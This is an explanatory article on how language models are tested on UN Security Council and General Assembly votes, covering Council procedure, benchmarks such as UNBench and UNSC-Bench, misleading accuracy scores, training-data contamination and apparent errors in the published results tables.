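# Testing language models on multilateral diplomatic decisions: benchmarks from public records, leakage from training data, and what a score can justify

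## How the UN Security Council decides and what it puts on record

Multilateral diplomacy is the work of reaching common decisions among several states. Researchers test how well language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, understand it by turning public records into questions with known answers, such as how a country voted on a text or whether the text passed. Most of those records come from the United Nations, and many from its Security Council. A model may answer correctly because it can work out where a country's interests lie, or because the result was in its training text, some of which was written after the votes. Much of the research tries to tell these two explanations apart. The record also has limits that come from the way the Council works.

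### Fifteen members, nine votes and a veto

The Security Council is the UN body that can authorise military action and impose sanctions. Five of its 15 members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the other ten serve two-year terms, as the civil society alliance CIVICUS explains in *UN Security Council*.

Each Council member has one vote, and a decision needs nine votes in favour. On anything except procedure, any permanent member can veto a decision by voting against it, even if the other fourteen members support it. A permanent member that dislikes a text but does not want to block it can abstain, and the text still passes if it has nine votes, according to the UN's *Vote and Majority Required*. Russia and China abstained on 11 March 2026, when the Council condemned Iran's strikes on its Gulf neighbours by 13 votes to none, according to PBS's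 *Russia and China veto watered down UN resolution*. In 2020 the Council adopted resolution 2504 with only one permanent member in favour, a case that Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws discuss on the website that updates their handbook, *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*.

Sievers and Daws count a permanent member's vote against a draft as a veto only when the draft has at least the nine votes in favour it needs to pass. On 30 October 2026, Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara that had won 11 votes. A rival Russian draft then got three votes in favour and one against, with 11 abstentions, according to Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026). The one vote against was American, but the United States did not have to use its veto because the draft was six votes short, as Lederer (2026) pointed out in *Rival US and Russia resolutions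 on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*.

The same tally can also produce different outcomes, because a veto can block a substantive decision but not a procedural one. In March 2026, China and Russia tried to stop a briefing on sanctions against Iran and lost the procedural vote by 11 to two, with two abstentions. In April, they opposed a draft on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. The tally was the same, but their vetoes blocked the draft.

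### One draft, from the first text to the vote

The *penholder* is the Council member that writes a draft and leads the talks on it. The role is informal and unevenly spread. France, the United Kingdom and the United States hold or share it on 34 of the Council's 45 active agenda items, according to *The Security Council and the Power of the Pen* (2026) by Security Council Report, a non-profit that follows the Council's work. *Sponsors* are the states that put their names to a draft, and they need not have written any of it or sit on the Council. In 2021, 113 states from the wider UN membership co-sponsored a draft on climate and security led by Ireland and Niger, but Russia vetoed it.

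Negotiations follow no fixed template, but Security Council Report describes a common pattern for renewing a peacekeeping mandate, which takes about two to three weeks. The penholder sounds out the permanent members, emails a "zero draft" to all fifteen members, and holds one or more rounds of talks, often line by line. The draft then goes through a *silence procedure*, in which the text stands unless a member objects ("breaks silence") before a deadline. Delegations consult their capitals for instructions throughout. Finally, the penholder puts the text "in blue", the form in which it goes to a vote, usually within 24 hours.

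*Middle East Crisis* (Security Council Report, 2026) describes more difficult negotiations over the Hormuz draft. Bahrain, then an elected member, circulated the zero draft on 21 March, after Iran had attacked merchant ships and disrupted traffic through the strait. That version invoked Chapter VII of the UN Charter, under which the Council can authorise force, and would have let states use "all necessary means" to keep the strait open. China and Russia objected that this could legitimise force without clear limits, and that the text did not address the causes of the war. They broke silence twice. France, which wanted any use of force to be strictly defensive, also broke silence, with support from Greece.

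Bahrain made concessions over several revisions. The third dropped the explicit mention of Chapter VII but kept the authorisation of force. The fourth narrowed the area the authorisation covered and added a time limit. After closed consultations on 1 April, requested by France, Bahrain put a text in blue for a vote on 3 April, then postponed the vote. The sixth revision no longer authorised force and only "strongly encouraged" interested states to coordinate defensive efforts, such as escorting merchant ships.

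On 7 April, Bahrain's foreign minister, presiding because Bahrain held the Council's presidency that month, put Bahrain's own draft to a show of hands and announced the result. *UN / STRAIT OF HORMUZ RESOLUTION* (2026), from the UN's video service, UNifeed, reproduces the announcement. Eleven members voted in favour, China and Russia voted against, and Colombia and Pakistan abstained. After the vote, Russia's ambassador called the text "a blank check" for further escalation, and China's ambassador criticised it for leaving out the root causes of the conflict. Iran, which has no seat on the Council, also spoke.

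### What the UN publishes

The official record of this episode contains the draft as members voted on it (document S/2026/273), the tally with each member's vote, and a verbatim record of the speeches made in the open meeting. *Journey of a Security Council resolution* (2024), a UN explainer carried by Global Issues, explains that the UN numbers and files drafts that reach a vote, whether they pass or fail. English editions of the verbatim records, such as *The situation in the Middle East* (2017), translate speeches given in other languages, so anyone who works from them does not see the original wording of Russian and Chinese positions.

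Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a test called UNBench from Council documents. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science*, they report that drafts, votes and transcripts were in separate parts of the UN's database, with some sponsor lists missing and some links broken. They matched the records by document number. Failed drafts never receive a resolution number, so they had to identify those from the official notes.

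The Council's published documents omit most of the bargaining. It keeps no public record of its informal consultations, and Cafiero, Cointet and Mallard (2025) complain in *Digital Accountability can re-legitimate Multilateralism* that readers of an adopted resolution see the final wording and the sponsors' names but not the earlier drafts. Governments don't normally publish the instructions they send to their diplomats either. Outsiders know of the Hormuz revisions only through Security Council Report, which hedges much of its account with "it appears", and through diplomats who speak to reporters anonymously, as two did to Arab News for *Bahrain postpones vote on UN resolution aimed at reopening Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The tally records France as one of eleven votes in favour, but not that it had broken silence over an earlier version because it wanted any use of force to be strictly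 defensive.

Some drafts leave even less of a record. France prepared its own Hormuz text in March and showed it to a few members without formally tabling it. In 2017 the ten elected members wrote a joint draft on a chemical attack in Syria as an alternative to rival Western and Russian texts, but it never came to a vote. Sponsors can also withdraw a draft. As early as the Council's tenth meeting, they withdrew one in favour of a statement by the president, according to Security Council Report's summary of *S/PV.10*. A withdrawn draft may remain available as a document, but it has no vote count, so a test that asks how states voted cannot include it.

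The voting record is therefore a selected sample of negotiations, weighted towards those that succeeded. Sponsors count votes beforehand. According to Sievers and Daws, a low tally does not help a proposal, so when a draft gets fewer than nine votes, its sponsors have usually misjudged how members would vote. Penholders also rewrite texts until enough members can accept them, so the wording a model reads in a test already reflects the objections of the states whose votes it has to predict. As a result, most drafts put to a vote are adopted. In 2025 the Council adopted 44 resolutions, 61.4% of them unanimously, the lowest share since the Cold War. Vetoes that year stopped two draft resolutions and two amendments, according to Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Even 2024, which had the most vetoed drafts since 1986, had only seven, according to the same organisation's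 *In Hindsights* (2026).

The failures that reach a vote are also not typical of failed negotiations. Russia often answers Western drafts with rival texts and puts them in blue without the usual talks, and most of these lack the votes to pass. Bahrain went ahead with a vote in April although China and Russia had urged it not to. A country may want a public defeat, or to make an opponent cast a public veto, and the text of a draft reveals neither motive.

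### Recorded votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly gives researchers far more votes than the Security Council. Each of the 193 UN members has one vote, and none has a veto. A resolution needs a simple majority of those voting for or against, or two-thirds on important questions. Any member can take part in the drafting. The Assembly adopts most of its resolutions without a vote, but when a member asks for a *recorded vote*, the UN publishes whether each country voted yes, voted no, abstained or did not vote. One recorded vote can give a test well over a hundred answers, compared with fifteen from a Council vote.

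A United States vote against a text blocks it in the Council, but in the Assembly a government can oppose a popular resolution without stopping it. Predicting Assembly votes well therefore doesn't show that a model can predict when a permanent member will use its veto. Assembly votes are also a selected sample, since texts that pass by consensus leave no individual positions to predict.

### Models, training cutoffs and benchmarks

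A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Developers set these numbers roughly at random, then run the network over a huge collection of web pages, books and other documents. At each point, they compare its prediction with the actual next word and adjust the numbers slightly to make that word more probable. After trillions of these comparisons, the network has learned grammar and many facts, and it can repeat some passages nearly word for word. Developers then train it to follow instructions, using sample answers and ratings of its own answers. The finished model can recall what its training documents contained, especially things that many of them repeated, although it does not store the documents as files to look up.

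The *training cutoff* is the date after which a model's training data contains no text. A model with a cutoff in February 2026 cannot have been trained on reports of the Hormuz vote of 7 April, but one with a cutoff in June may have been trained on the tally in several languages, so a question about the vote may test its memory.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers, so researchers can compare models on equal terms. One example, UNBench, uses documents from 1994 to 2024. *Contamination* is any overlap between a model's training data and a benchmark's questions or answers that can raise the model's score. For past UN votes, the overlapping text may be the official record or a news story that reports the result.

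### How a score of 97% can mean very little

The choice of score matters a good deal because most votes are in favour. Suppose a test has 100 votes, of which 97 are in favour, two are abstentions and one is against. A model that answers "in favour" every time, without reading anything, has an *accuracy* (the share of answers that are correct) of 97%.

Other scores are calculated separately for each possible answer. *Recall* is the share of cases with a given correct answer that the model gets right. *Precision* is the share of cases where the model gives that answer and is correct, out of all the cases where it gives that answer. The model that always says "in favour" gets all 97 votes in favour right, so its recall for that answer is 100% and its precision is 97%. Its recall is zero for both abstentions and votes against. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the recalls, here (100 + 0 +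 0) / 3, or 33%. With three possible answers, any model that always gives the same one gets this score.

*F1* combines precision and recall for one answer into a single number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. *Macro F1* is the plain average of F1 over the possible answers, so the one vote against counts as much as the 97 in favour. The model that always answers "in favour" has an F1 of 0.98 on that answer. It never gives the other two answers, and researchers usually count F1 as zero in that case, so its macro F1 is 0.33.

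A second invented model, tested on the same 100 votes, correctly labels the two abstentions and the one vote against but mislabels seven votes in favour as abstentions.

| Invented model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "in favour" | 97% | 33% | 0.33 |
| Finds every dissent, with seven false alarms | 93% | 98% | 0.78 |

The first model has the higher accuracy, although it would miss every veto. The second model has the higher balanced accuracy and macro F1. It mislabels seven votes in favour as abstentions, which barely lowers its balanced accuracy because there are 97 votes in favour. Its macro F1 falls further, because only two of its nine "abstention" answers are right. Both scores also depend heavily on very few cases. If the second model had labelled the single "against" vote an abstention, its accuracy would have dropped by one point, to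 92%, and its balanced accuracy from 98% to 64%.

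## UNBench: four tests made from Security Council documents

UNBench contains four tests based on Security Council business from 1994 to 2024. A model has to pick a co-sponsor for a draft, vote on a draft as the representative of a named state, predict whether the Council adopted it, and write the speech a state gave in the meeting. Liang and colleagues presented UNBench at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They meant it to follow a draft through the whole process, whereas earlier collections of UN documents had votes without texts, or speeches without votes.

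The seven chatbot-style models tested on UNBench came out in 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have replaced them all, so their scores are weak evidence of what a model can do today. How the tests were built still matters because anyone who runs UNBench on a newer model uses the same tests, and some of the published numbers are wrong.

### From UN files to test questions

Liang and colleagues first downloaded the draft resolutions, then looked up the voting records by resolution number and matched the transcripts by meeting record number. Most documents were PDFs with columns, footnotes and text in several languages. Ordinary PDF software gave uneven results on them, so the team used LlamaParse, which uses a language model to turn pages into plain text.

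The researchers labeled each draft as adopted or rejected by checking the official notes against the index of resolutions. They also standardized country names, though apparently not everywhere, since their statistics list 209 different draft authors and the UN has 193 members. Some of the extra names may be former states, and the rest may be leftover spelling variants.

The four tests draw on different parts of the collection:

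| Test | Source material | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a co-sponsor | 1,300 drafts | 355,126 |
| Vote as a state | 1,162 drafts | 17,430 |
| Predict adoption | 1,978 drafts | 1,978 |
| Write a statement | 1,752 meetings | 7,394 |

For the first three tests, Liang and colleagues set aside the earlier material for training and the later material for testing, to imitate predicting the future from the past. Only two of the nine models used the training material. These were BERT and DeBERTa, older and much smaller networks that researchers train to sort texts into categories. The other seven were chatbot-style models that answered without further training: GPT-4o from OpenAI, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and three sizes of Meta's Llama. GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023, so it covers most of the period the test questions come from. The split by date therefore doesn't prevent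 a chatbot-style model from reproducing a result from its training data, a kind of contamination that Liang and colleagues list among their limitations.

### Choosing a co-sponsor

In the first test, the model plays a state drafting a resolution. It receives the draft and a list of two to five countries, and must pick the only one that co-sponsored it. Liang and colleagues call that country a "co-penholder", but the labels come from lists of sponsors, not penholders. A correct answer therefore shows that the model can tell which state would put its name to a draft, but not whether it can tell which would help negotiate it.

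GPT-4o picked the right country 72.6% of the time from two options, 61.3% from three, 51.1% from four and 46.4% from five. Guessing would give 50%, 33%, 25% and 20%. DeepSeek-V3 came second, with 69.5% from two options and 42.2% from five. The smallest Llama model, with about a billion parameters, was only a little better than guessing, with 58.1% from two options and 26.9% from five.

A small number of drafts may weigh heavily in these figures. The 355,126 questions average 273 per draft, but the average draft has seven authors, who form only 42 ordered pairs. If each ordered pair produces a question, a draft with 60 sponsors produces 3,540. Drafts with very long sponsor lists would then dominate the score, even though a shared signature on such drafts is the weakest sign of a close partnership.

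BERT's result cannot serve as a baseline for the other models, although Liang and colleagues take it as evidence that the task needs a large language model. BERT got 1.1% of the answers right with two options and 1.0% with five. Random guessing between two options would get 50% right, and reversing BERT's two-option answers would get about 99% right. The score also hardly changes between two options and five, which suggests that BERT was not choosing from the list at all. It may have had to name one country out of all 209 authors, where random guessing would be right about 0.5% of the time.

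### Writing a statement

For the speech-writing test, the model receives the draft, the result, every state's vote and any speeches already given in the debate, then writes one state's speech. Since the state's vote is given, the model only has to work out how its ambassador would have explained it. Real speeches in the collection average 450 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Liang and colleagues scored each generated speech by its similarity to the real one. One measure, ROUGE, counts overlapping words and phrases. Another uses a neural network, Sentence-BERT, to turn each speech into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares the two lists. Identical texts score 1 on both. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest ROUGE score, 0.207, and tied with Qwen2.5-7B on similarity of meaning, at 0.623. GPT-4o was just behind on both, with 0.199 and 0.619. The Llama models had ROUGE scores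 of only 0.03 to 0.04. The largest of them is about the size of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which scored around 0.2, so the low scores may be due to cut-off or malformed text rather than poor diplomacy.

Liang and colleagues describe a score of 0.623 as strong alignment with the meaning and tone of the real speeches, but they give no reference point for judging this. Speeches in one debate share a subject and conventional courtesies, so the real speeches of two opposed ambassadors might also be fairly similar. Comparing each generated speech with another country's speech from the same meeting would show how much of the score comes from the topic alone.

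Similarity scores also miss the errors that would matter most to a diplomat. Suppose an ambassador said, "We abstained because the text does not protect the sovereignty of the host state." A model that drops the word "not" makes the position nonsensical but keeps nearly all the vocabulary. A model that invents a promise of troops in an otherwise faithful speech would have its score lowered very little, while one that states the right position in different words would lose more, at least on ROUGE. When the original speech was in Russian or Chinese, the model's text is compared with wording that is partly the UN translator's. Liang and colleagues propose adding ratings by GPT-4 and by political scientists in later versions.

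### Voting and adoption scores in the wrong columns

In the main table, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy on the other two tests is 0.823 for voting and 0.677 for adoption. The appendix to the extended version has these two numbers swapped.

DeBERTa's scores show that the appendix is right and the main table is wrong. The main table gives DeBERTa 0.500 for voting and 0.333 for adoption. But a model that always gives the same answer scores one third on voting, which has three possible answers, and one half on adoption, which has two, so the 0.333 must belong to voting and the 0.500 to adoption. Swapping the column headings would not fix the main table, because the rows for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B already have the tests in the right order.

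The mistake carries over into the discussion of the results, where Liang and colleagues credit GPT-4o with the best voting simulation based on the 0.823 figure. In the appendix, GPT-4o's voting score is 0.677, slightly below the 0.699 of Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model.

They also single out Llama-3.2-3B for the highest macro F1 on adoption, 0.402. Its precision and recall on that test confirm that the figure comes from its adoption answers. But in the same column, the figures for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the other two Llama models come from voting, and those for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B come from adoption but are not macro F1, so the column cannot show which model was best. In the appendix, Llama-3.2-3B's row for voting largely repeats its row for adoption, so it has no usable voting result.

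The table below follows the appendix, except for the last two columns, which are computed. Liang and colleagues don't publish these counts, but their reported precision, recall and accuracy fit a test set of 989 drafts (exactly half of the 1,978), including 53 that the Council rejected.

| Model | Voting: balanced accuracy | Voting: macro F1 | Adoption: balanced accuracy | Rejected drafts caught, of 53 | Adopted drafts wrongly called rejected, of 936 |
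|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer every time | 0.333 | 0.328 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.677 | 0.363 | 0.823 | 35 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.668 | 0.351 | 0.724 | 24 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.699 | 0.375 | 0.578 | 10 | 30 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.426 | 0.268 | 0.529 | 8 | 87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.357 | 0.359 | 0.530 | 4 | 15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | no usable score | no usable score | 0.597 | 36 | 455 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.320 | 0.326 | 0.546 | 13 | 143 |

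On voting, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy is about twice that of a model that always votes in favour, but its macro F1 is barely higher because it was usually wrong when it predicted an abstention or a vote against. Its precision, averaged over the three answers, is 0.400. Its precision on votes in favour must be at least about 0.97, because that is roughly their share of the test, which leaves an average of 0.10 to 0.12 for the other two answers. Always voting in favour would have given a plain accuracy of about 97%, compared with 92.2% for GPT-4o and 93.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, the highest of the seven models.

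### The voting test has almost no vetoes

The 1,162 drafts in the voting test drew 17,020 votes in favour, 391 abstentions and 16 votes against. Three of the 17,430 votes are missing from these totals. The adoption test, which covers the same three decades, includes 98 rejected drafts. Since every veto is a vote against, the 16 votes against can account for at most 16 vetoed drafts, and some of those votes may have come from elected members who opposed a text that passed.

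The gap probably comes from how Liang and colleagues linked their records. They looked up votes by resolution number "when applicable", and rejected drafts never get a resolution number. Most or all of the 98 rejected drafts, along with their votes, would then have dropped out of the voting test. This doesn't fully explain why the voting test is smaller, because the adoption test has 1,880 adopted drafts and the voting test has at most 1,162.

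These votes are available. *UNSC-Bench* (Nangia, Gokrani and Lazzaroni, 2026) collects 211 vetoed drafts from 1947 to 2025 with the votes of all five permanent members, and 265 of those votes were against. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) compares models' votes with the recorded votes on 66 failed drafts.

The rest of UNBench's voting test is mainly a test of abstentions on texts that passed. An appendix table that counts how often pairs of states voted in favour together implies that about half of the dissenting votes came from Russia and China. On 69 drafts, neither country voted in favour. Liang and colleagues call these cases "disagreement" between Russia and China, but both declined to support the drafts, so the cases are closer to agreement.

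The balanced accuracies are also fragile because there are so few votes against. If the later half of the material contains eight of the 16 votes against, predicting one more of them correctly raises balanced accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. Even if all 16 were in the test, one vote would change it by 2.1 points. Qwen2.5-7B leads GPT-4o by 2.2 points, a gap that a single vote could easily explain.

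Liang and colleagues suggest that small states could use such simulations to identify likely opponents. But a model could do well on this test without having to recognise a draft that a permanent member was prepared to block.

### How much GPT-4o adds on adoption

The adoption test does include drafts that failed, and GPT-4o did best on it. It correctly identified 35 of the 53 rejected drafts and wrongly predicted that 14 adopted drafts would be rejected, for an accuracy of 96.8%. Always answering "adopted" would give 94.6%, or 21 fewer correct answers out of 989.

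That is a real improvement, but it rests on only 53 drafts. The 95% interval for 35 out of 53 is roughly 53% to 77%, and it assumes that the drafts are independent, which they often aren't. When the same permanent member vetoes several texts on one conflict, a model that identifies the conflict may get them all right, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

DeepSeek-V3 was more cautious about predicting rejection. It correctly identified 24 rejected drafts and wrongly predicted rejection for only five others, so 83% of its rejection predictions were correct, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. Llama-3.2-3B identified 36 rejected drafts, one more than GPT-4o, by predicting rejection for about half of all drafts. Of the seven models, only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were more accurate than always answering "adopted".

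PR AUC, one of the scores in the main table, makes this hard to see. It is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall, usually drawn by varying how readily a model flags a case. The models here gave only a yes or a no, so the curve has one real point, joined to its two ends by straight lines. A model that never predicts a rejection gets an area of (1 + 53/989) / 2, or 0.527. DeBERTa has exactly this score, which is higher than those of five of the seven chatbot-style models, all of which caught at least some of the rejected drafts.

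### Clues in the text of a draft

A test of prediction fails if the input contains the answer. The published text of an adopted resolution includes its number and adoption date, so a model could tell that it passed. Liang and colleagues describe the input as draft resolutions, which don't give the outcome because the UN issues them before the vote. They explain how they handled labels and country names and matched records, but they don't mention searching the converted text for traces of the result.

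Less direct clues are unavoidable, and some are fair. A diplomat would also know that a routine extension of a peacekeeping mandate is likely to pass. Drafts also cite earlier resolutions by number and year, so a model can often estimate when an undated text was written. This may be enough for the model to recall the result of a vote that took place before its training cutoff.

Liang and colleagues tested GPT-4o with added context, either the date or the draft's authors. On voting, balanced accuracy barely changed, from 0.677 to 0.673 with dates and 0.684 with authors. On adoption, it rose from 0.823 to 0.888 with dates and 0.859 with authors.

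With the dates, GPT-4o caught 43 of the 53 rejected drafts instead of 35. But false alarms rose from 14 to about 33 (calculated from the reported balanced accuracy and recall), so plain accuracy fell from 96.8% to about 95.7%. With the authors' names, there were nearly 50 false alarms. The extra context seems to have made GPT-4o more likely to predict rejection, and enough of those predictions were correct to raise its balanced accuracy.

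The effect of the dates has two possible explanations. The model may use a date to infer what relations between the major powers were like at the time, as an analyst would. It may also use the date to narrow down which vote the question is about, which makes the result easier to recall. The experiment cannot separate the two. The names of a draft's sponsors are easier to defend as an input, because delegations normally know them before they vote.

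### Before and after October 2023

Liang and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's results on drafts from before and after its October 2023 training cutoff. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.675 to 0.528 on voting but stayed close to 0.82 on adoption. On the face of it, GPT-4o had relied on memory to predict individual votes but could predict whether a draft would be adopted without it.

The drop in balanced accuracy on voting is less clear than it looks, because macro F1 rose slightly over the same divide, from 0.360 to 0.376. One possible explanation is that the later part contained no votes against, in which case balanced accuracy would average two recalls instead of three. If GPT-4o had been good at spotting the few earlier votes against, losing that category would lower its average even if it handled the other votes as well as before.

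The adoption result has a more basic problem, because the published scores imply an implausible number of recent drafts. GPT-4o's accuracy on the full test set has to be the weighted average of its accuracy on the two parts, so the scores imply that the later part contains about 577 drafts, 31 of them rejected. That part covers only the fifteen months from October 2023 to the end of 2024. The 1,978 drafts over 31 years average about 64 a year, or some 80 in fifteen months. At that rate, the Council would need nine years to produce 577. The number of rejections is just as implausible. Permanent members vetoed only seven drafts in 2024, and the few others that failed for lack of votes would not bring the total close to 31.

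Either the published accuracies contain an error, or the "unseen" part includes hundreds of drafts that the Council voted on well before GPT-4o's cutoff. In both cases, the steady 0.82 is not good evidence that GPT-4o can predict adoptions missing from its training data. Even with a correct split, the later votes might be harder or easier to predict than the earlier ones.

It would also leave very few rejected drafts to test on. Eighty drafts might include ten rejections. If a model correctly identified seven of them, the 95% interval for the share it can identify would run from about 40% to 89%, a range that fits both a mediocre model and an excellent one.

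### Scores for newer models

The closest results for more recent models come from UNSC-Bench. Nangia and colleagues asked GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025 and has since replaced, to vote as each of the five permanent members. It reached a macro F1 of 0.68 as China and 0.57 as France. GPT-4o scored much lower on UNBench, at 0.363, but the two tests use very different material. Vetoed drafts make up 45% of the texts in UNSC-Bench, and it scores only the permanent members. Because it includes many more votes against and abstentions, correct predictions of dissent are less rare, and a few false alarms lower the score much less.

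## Other tests that ask models to predict recorded votes

Nangia and colleagues built UNSC-Bench around vetoes. They combined 211 vetoed drafts from the UN's list of vetoes with 258 adopted texts from a research collection, 469 in all. Each has five votes to predict, one per permanent member, for a total of 2,345. They tested 26 models, from Qwen3-0.6B, which is small enough to run on a phone, to GPT-5.

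### A sample full of vetoes

The United States voted against 91 of the 469 drafts and Russia against 106. Those votes are enough to measure how well a model recognises opposition, but the same model would score lower on ordinary Council business.

Suppose a model correctly predicts 80% of American votes against and wrongly predicts a vote against on 5% of the other drafts. On UNSC-Bench, it would identify about 73 of the 91 votes against and raise 19 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.80 on that answer. On a set of 1,000 drafts, 20 of which the United States opposed, it would identify 16 and raise 49 false alarms. Its error rates would be the same, but its F1 would fall to 0.38 because most of its predicted votes against would be wrong.

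The choice of adopted texts may matter too. Nangia and colleagues kept a resolution if they could find the draft in English and the votes of all five permanent members. These conditions can hardly explain why they included only 154 adopted texts since 1990, when UNBench has 1,880 from 1994 to 2024. The paper doesn't explain how they chose the 154, and votes on routine mandate renewals would be easier to predict than votes on contested texts.

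The drafts also span a long period, but the prompt contains only a state's name and the draft, with no separate date. At least 113 of the drafts are from before 1970, when the government in Taiwan held China's seat. A model playing "China" on a draft from 1955 has to infer from the text that it should vote like an American ally. Nangia and colleagues mention that they merged Soviet and Russian votes, but not that China's representation changed. This ambiguity may partly explain why models of similar general ability differed more on China than on the other states.

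### With and without a country to represent

Nangia and colleagues used a role-play prompt to have the model vote as the representative of a named state, and a neutral prompt to have it vote on its own judgment. They compared the neutral votes with each permanent member's votes. The table shows GPT-5's macro F1 under both prompts. The column for a model that always votes yes is calculated from the vote counts.

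| State | Yes / no / abstain | Always yes | GPT-5, neutral | GPT-5, role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 348 / 21 / 100 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| France | 374 / 17 / 78 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Russia | 279 / 106 / 84 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| United Kingdom | 351 / 30 / 88 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| United States | 312 / 91 / 66 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.77 |

Under the neutral prompt, models voted yes on 70% to 99% of the drafts. GPT-5 voted yes on 95%, so it must have supported at least 185 of the 211 vetoed texts. A neutral vote has no correct answer, and sponsors write drafts to sound reasonable, so these yes votes aren't mistakes in themselves. Nangia and colleagues conclude that models have no diplomatic alignment of their own. They also note that GPT-5 came closest to France, but a model that always voted yes would also match France better than any other state.

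Naming the state more than triples GPT-5's score for Russia, and even its lowest score, for France, is well above the score for always predicting yes. France voted no only 17 times, and GPT-5's F1 on those votes was 0.40, compared with 0.79 on Russia's 106 no votes. Part of the gap between the two countries therefore comes from France's small number of no votes. Nangia and colleagues rank Russia as the easiest state to predict on average, but their full table of results puts the United States first, with an average macro F1 of 0.48 against 0.44 for Russia.

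Many of the smaller models gained little from the role. Mistral 7B scored between 0.27 and 0.33 across the five states, about the same as always voting yes.

### Home countries and prompt languages

Nangia and colleagues found that Chinese models had no advantage in predicting China's votes, even though they may have read more Chinese media and official statements. All five Chinese configurations in the main comparison did best when playing the United States, and none of the French or Russian models did best on its own country.

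Comparing one model's scores across countries is a weak test, though, because some countries are harder for all models. A better test compares how much Chinese and American models' scores drop when they switch from playing the United States to playing China. The average drop is 0.14 for both groups, which supports the original conclusion. The French and Russian models are harder to judge because they were mostly weak on every country.

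Some models' scores changed a lot with the language of the prompt. Nangia and colleagues translated the instructions into Chinese, French and Russian and used the UN's official versions of the drafts in those languages. The table shows F1 scores for predicting American votes against the drafts.

| Model | English | Chinese | French | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
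| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K2, thinking | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

When prompted in Russian, Kimi K2, a Chinese model, did not correctly predict any American "no" votes. Its published scores imply that its F1 on "yes" votes also fell, from about 0.86 in English to 0.62 in Russian. Always voting "yes" would have scored 0.80, so the model wasn't simply voting "yes" more often. It may have abstained much more, or the scoring program may have misread some answers, because the Russian prompt asks for the vote in Russian words. The paper doesn't give the vote counts needed to tell which happened.

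These figures also conflict with the paper's breakdown by answer, which gives Kimi K2 an F1 of 0.44 on votes against, not 0.61, for the same country and English prompts. The figures for Claude and DeepSeek differ between the two tables as well, and Nangia and colleagues don't explain why. They published the language results only for the American role, where the effect was largest, so it's still an open question whether a Russian prompt helps a model predict Russia's votes.

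### Why stronger models score higher

Role-play scores rose with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects that Nangia and colleagues used as a measure of general ability, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.80 depending on the state. Most weaker models scored about the same, while a few strong ones scored far higher. For the United Kingdom, an exponential curve accounted for 83% of the variation between models, compared with 54% for a straight line. Nangia and colleagues suggest that diplomatic role-play emerges above a certain level of ability. However, the top four models were GPT-5 and three "thinking" variants, which write out their reasoning before they answer, so reasoning time may explain the jump as much as a threshold in ability does.

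Larger models trained on more text tend to score higher on exams and retain more facts, so the correlation could reflect better reasoning, better memory of the votes, or both.

Comparing a model with its thinking variant is more informative. With thinking on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0.46 to 0.57 as China and from 0.41 to 0.55 as France, and DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 0.44 to 0.66 as Russia. If the two modes share training data, extra knowledge can't explain these gains. But reasoning can also help a model use memorized information, for example by identifying the draft and then retrieving who vetoed it.

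Nangia and colleagues concede that they cannot fully rule out memorization, but say their results suggest that models do not simply recall the outcomes. They don't specify which results. Even GPT-5 made many errors, so the models were not recalling every vote. But a model that had memorized the famous vetoes and guessed the rest could get similar scores. The high yes rate under neutral prompts isn't evidence against memorization either, because those prompts asked for the model's own judgment rather than what happened.

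The paper doesn't compare scores on drafts from before and after each model's training cutoff. UNSC-Bench has only 46 drafts from the 2020s, so few would fall after the cutoff. Distinguishing memory from judgment would require more votes from after the cutoff, or a model with no memory of the votes.

As with UNBench, the input may also reveal the result. Nangia and colleagues used draft texts and left out adopted resolutions whose drafts they couldn't find. But the one adopted example in their appendix has a resolution number, S/RES/43 (1948), which may be only a label in their files.

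### Sixty-six drafts that failed

Choi, Choi and colleagues, in *As Eastern Powers, I Will Veto*, went further and left adopted texts out of their voting test. They had collected 515 adopted and 66 rejected drafts from 2013 to 2024 but used only the rejected ones. They wanted to measure how readily a model votes against a draft when it plays a given state, and an adopted resolution never has a permanent member's vote against it.

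The paper treats any permanent member's vote against a draft as a veto, but its sample includes many drafts that failed for lack of support. Britain voted against 16 of them and France against 15, although neither country has cast a veto since 1989. Some of the votes in this sample were therefore symbolic, because the draft was going to fail anyway. UNSC-Bench leaves such drafts out, so a French vote against a draft is a veto there but almost certainly isn't one in this sample.

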